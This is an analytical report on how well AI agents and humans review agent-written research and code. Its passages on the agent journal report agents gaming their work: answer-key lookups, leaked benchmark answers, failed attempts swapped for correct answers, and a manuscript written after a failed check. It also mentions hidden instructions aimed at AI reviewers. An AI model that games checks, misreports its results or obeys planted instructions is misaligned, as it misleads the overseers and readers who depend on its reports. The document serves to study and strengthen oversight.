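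*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports some encouraging results on checking. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from, and when agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

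In the last week one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that price a company could have every document reviewed many times, though this would help only if the reviews were good.

### Referees who read only the text

The journal's referees normally read the paper without its code. The study gave them 16 drafts with a known flaw, and a corrected version of each, to see what they could detect.

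| | Flawed drafts | Corrected drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Referees raised the objection | 11 | 10 |
| Referees did not raise it | 5 | 6 |

The referees caught 11 of 16 flaws (69%), but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected drafts, a false-alarm rate of 62.5%. Of their 21 objections, 11 (52%) concerned a flawed draft, barely better than chance.

In practice, most drafts probably don't have the particular flaw a referee is looking for. If 20 of 100 drafts have it, then at these rates the referees would object to about 14 of those 20 and to 50 of the other 80. An objection would raise the chance that a draft has the flaw from 20% to 22%, and no objection would lower it to 17%. An editor would learn almost nothing from these reviews, and acting on them would mean sending back 64 drafts, 50 of which don't have the flaw.

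With only sixteen pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%, and the false-alarm rate from 39% to 82%, so the referees may have had some ability that the test was too small to show. The false alarms occurred because the corrected drafts disclosed the limitation and the referees then objected to it. The agent editor said that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The difference matters a lot to readers, who can take a disclosed weakness into account.

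A chance event showed what the referees were missing. When the journal ran out of credit and the panel paused, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious gap between code and claim in each:

- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

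A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. None of this was visible in the manuscripts, which is consistent with the audit of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, where an automated auditor's accuracy was 51% from papers alone and 74% with logs and code.

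### Turning objections into tests

A guest editor at the journal went further, turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the authors' data. Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises accuracy by an average of 2 points across five datasets, and a referee suspects that the gain comes from just one of them. If the gains are 9, 0, −1, 1 and 1 points, the average falls to 0.25 points when a script leaves out the first dataset, which settles the question in the referee's favor.

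| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' judgement of severity was useful, since major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely as other criticisms to overturn the conclusion. But it was not reliable enough to act on without testing the criticisms. Half of the major ones left the conclusion standing, and a journal that tested only major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned it.

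These numbers don't show that half of the papers were wrong, because several criticisms may concern one paper, and the guest editor may have picked criticisms that looked promising or were easy to test. They do suggest that cheap, text-only reviews are better for finding possible errors than for deciding whether a paper is sound. False alarms from such reviews matter much less when a script can dismiss them.

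Checking work by running code has limits too. *Beyond the Text* (2026) introduces a system that checks whether an agent's paper matches its code. Mismatches can arise without any intent to deceive, because agents keep revising the manuscript, the code and the settings. But *Beyond the Text* warns that code can match every claim and still rest on a flawed assumption or a badly designed experiment. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) turns research claims into executable tests and concludes that a pass "does not certify a research claim". Five of its own decisions relied only on the researchers' reported summaries, without the underlying data.

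Even a proof checker verifies only the statement it receives, so someone has to compare that statement with the theorem the paper claims. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points to a gap between the theorem announced in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version formalised in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

### Null results and what they mean

Like Kosmos, the agents made their worst mistakes when interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

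Suppose an agent tests whether a training method improves accuracy and measures a gain of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3 to a gain of 7. The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a gain of 5 points, which might be very valuable, so the agent should conclude that the experiment was too small to tell whether the method helps. If the agent instead writes "the method has no effect", a laboratory may drop a good idea, and later agents may cite the claim as settled.

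Recomputing the numbers can't reveal this error because the numbers are right. The error mattered more than usual here because only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Rewarding negative results as much as positive ones removed a reason to exaggerate successes, but agents still misinterpreted negative results.

Part of the remedy can be automated. Before the experiment, a person decides the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points. A program then allows the claim of no meaningful effect only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. An interval from −1 to 1.5 would qualify, unlike the one above. A person should set this threshold because doing so requires knowing what the result is for.

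Catching other errors requires someone who knows how the equipment behaves. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A service returns these errors when it receives too many requests. The plotting code worked, but the data did not measure self-improvement.

Judging which results deserve attention is just as hard. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports a blinded comparison with 202 human preprints, in which two language models gave the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00. The human papers scored higher on novelty, 7.45 to 7.05. These scores deserve little weight because the judges read only the text, and all 21 setups of hosted text-only judges in the study failed a basic sanity check using text with scrambled words. The agents'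 overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication.

Continual learning concerns how a model learns new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 papers on the subject accepted at major conferences, 76% proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' 125 studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves. People then had to sort through the output and decide which findings were worth pursuing, and no agent took over this part of the review.

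### Blind spots that reviewers share

About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. If authors and referees were paired at random, both would run on Claude about 44% of the time (⅔ × ⅔). Maier reports that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots. If a model has learned a wrong convention or tends to overlook a certain kind of leak, a referee running on that model is likely to miss the same mistake the author made.

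Adding referees doesn't help much with such errors. Suppose each referee misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, two referees together miss 9% and five miss about 0.2%. Now suppose instead that the model can't detect one flaw in five, and that each referee misses an eighth of the rest by chance. A single referee still misses 30%, but two together miss about 21%, and adding more can't bring that below 20%.

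| Referees | Flaws missed, independent referees | Flaws missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

The panel can never get below 20%, however large it is. Referees also agree when they all miss the same error, so a company that looked only at how often they agreed would take those errors as a sign that the work was sound.

Torres relays the experience of Yue Shen, whose team in a protein design competition used separate agents to coordinate, do and review the work. The separate reviewer helped, but errors remained because the agents shared assumptions. Using different models should help more. MoltJournal, another experimental journal for agents, draws its review panels from different model families where it can. But different companies train their models on much of the same text, and in the materials simulations four agents built on three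 different models all left out the van der Waals forces.

Conventional software can also share a blind spot. In *From Prose to Properties*, the automated validators that supplied the reference answers read evidence with the same program as the checker they were testing. If that program misread a table, both would make the same mistake, and the test would count the checker's answer as correct.

Authors can also manipulate agent referees. Torres mentions cases, collected by the website Retraction Watch, in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in published figures. A human referee would either miss the instructions or see them and reject the paper.

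### Human review at a company that doubled its output

These weaknesses are a reason to use human reviewers, but people have less and less time to review. The best evidence comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.

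The company reached that point in ten months, as agents and other AI tools came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI. They cautiously estimate that the tools raised a developer's output by 46%.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
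| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more careful reviewing than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

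Despite this, the quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat or declined. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The lost reviews may have been partly a waste of time. A reviewer who approves without comment may not have been catching much, and the automated reviewers may have caught some of what people used to catch. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

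But the two rates can't show that review was unnecessary. The merge rate measures what reviewers let through, so it stays high if they become lenient. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. An unnoticed error doesn't lead to a revert until it does visible damage, which may happen after the study ended. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code.

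The company had generous budgets and was keen on AI, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviews has fallen from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI in open-source projects received no outside review or comment, though many were for easy tasks.

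However, some evidence suggests that reviewers don't check code less carefully because AI wrote it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people. He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones by the same author in the same month. But reviewers have too much AI-written code to review, and individual changes have grown, so a change can get more comments in total but fewer per line.

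### How many faults do experts catch?

None of this measures how often an expert who does look carefully finds the fault. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence. It tested nine agents on open scientific problems, with help from scientists at several US national laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), 114 of the 135 papers had integrity defects and none met all the criteria scientists had set.

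That is a bad result for the agents, but it is weak evidence about the reviewers, because a count of the defects someone found leaves out those that everyone missed. To measure a detection rate, experts would have to review a mix of sound papers and papers with known faults, without being told which are which. The automated auditor's 74% comes from a test like this, and giving people a similar test would show whether they are better at the job or just slower. Without that comparison, there is no good basis for assuming that expert review removes most errors.

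A laboratory can estimate how often its own reviewers catch faults by planting one, such as a swapped column or a leaked test set, in some finished agent reports and mixing these with the ordinary reports sent for review. If the reviewers catch 15 of 20, the true rate is probably between 53% and 89%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. The laboratory should also count objections to the sound reports, because the 16 pairs of drafts show how misleading a detection rate is without the false alarms. It has to remove the planted faults before anyone uses the reports.

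### What a checkpoint needs

A review stops an error only if the reviewer's material contains evidence of the error, the reviewer is able to recognise it, they look at the material carefully, and the work stops when they object. The chance of stopping the error is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones are met.

Take a reviewer with good access (90%), few shared blind spots (80%) and real authority (90%), who reads only 21% of the work carefully, about the share with written comments in the company above. The checkpoint stops

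0.9 × 0.8 × 0.21 × 0.9 = 14%

of errors. Making everything except the reading perfect would raise this only to 21%. Having the reviewer read 60% of the work would raise it to 39%. A company should therefore find out which of the four is weakest before it buys a better reviewing agent or hires another expert.

Access means having the code, the data and the log, as the agent editor's 15 minutes showed. Fujimura released the plans, claims, code and review history of all five agent-written studies, along with checksums for the outside data. A checksum is a short string that changes if the file changes, so a reviewer can confirm that the data are the same. Links from numbers to files, like those in the ledger of the 936 agents, make it practical to trace a single suspicious figure.

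A reviewer's independence from the author depends partly on being a different model or person, and partly on what the reviewer sees. The agents that reviewed the port of Bun received the code without the author's reasoning, which could have persuaded them of the same mistake. Members of a panel should also give their verdicts before reading each other's, because a panel that converged on an early verdict would amount to one reviewer. When Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues showed agents one another's scores, the agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

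Review takes time, which limits how much a company can delegate. If reading a day's output properly takes two days, the queue grows until reviewers start to skim. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as production, deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The choice of which changes to read matters a great deal. Suppose reviewers can read 65 of 310 changes, 31 of the changes have a fault, and a careful reading catches 70% of faults. Reading 65 changes at random would catch between four and five faults on average. If an agent could rank the changes so that half of the faults were among the 65, the same reading would catch about eleven. An agent that raises too many false alarms to judge changes can still be useful for ranking them if its ranking is better than chance, and people should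 read a few of the low-ranked changes to check that it is.

Authority is the easiest condition to build into software. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where a safety agent must approve every experiment before it begins, and where agents can reject one another's results. OmniScientist, by contrast, wrote a full manuscript after a run that had failed its experiment check. Among people, authority also depends on incentives. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, so reviewers hurt the figure by blocking one and improved it by approving one unread.
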